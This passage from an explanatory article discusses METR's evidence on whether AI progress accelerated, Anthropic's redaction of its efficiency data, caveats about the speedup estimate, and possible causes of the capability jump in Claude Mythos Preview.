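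METR had the data to investigate whether unlocking outpaced pretraining. Anthropic showed it historical figures on algorithmic efficiency and overall model strength for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact the public version, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

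The acceleration is also less certain than the confidence interval suggests. According to Infobae, METR's own caveats include that the index favors easily verified tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress was slow then because developers were releasing smaller models, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic estimate of the speedup rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included models that the company had not yet released.

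Anthropic's experience gives some indirect support to the idea that pretraining picked up across the industry. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic credited human research for the jump in ability in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026, but kept the details secret. Outside observers suspected a larger or better pretraining run, which would fit the timing of the fall in OpenAI's loss. A breakthrough in reinforcement learning would fit what Anthropic has disclosed equally well.
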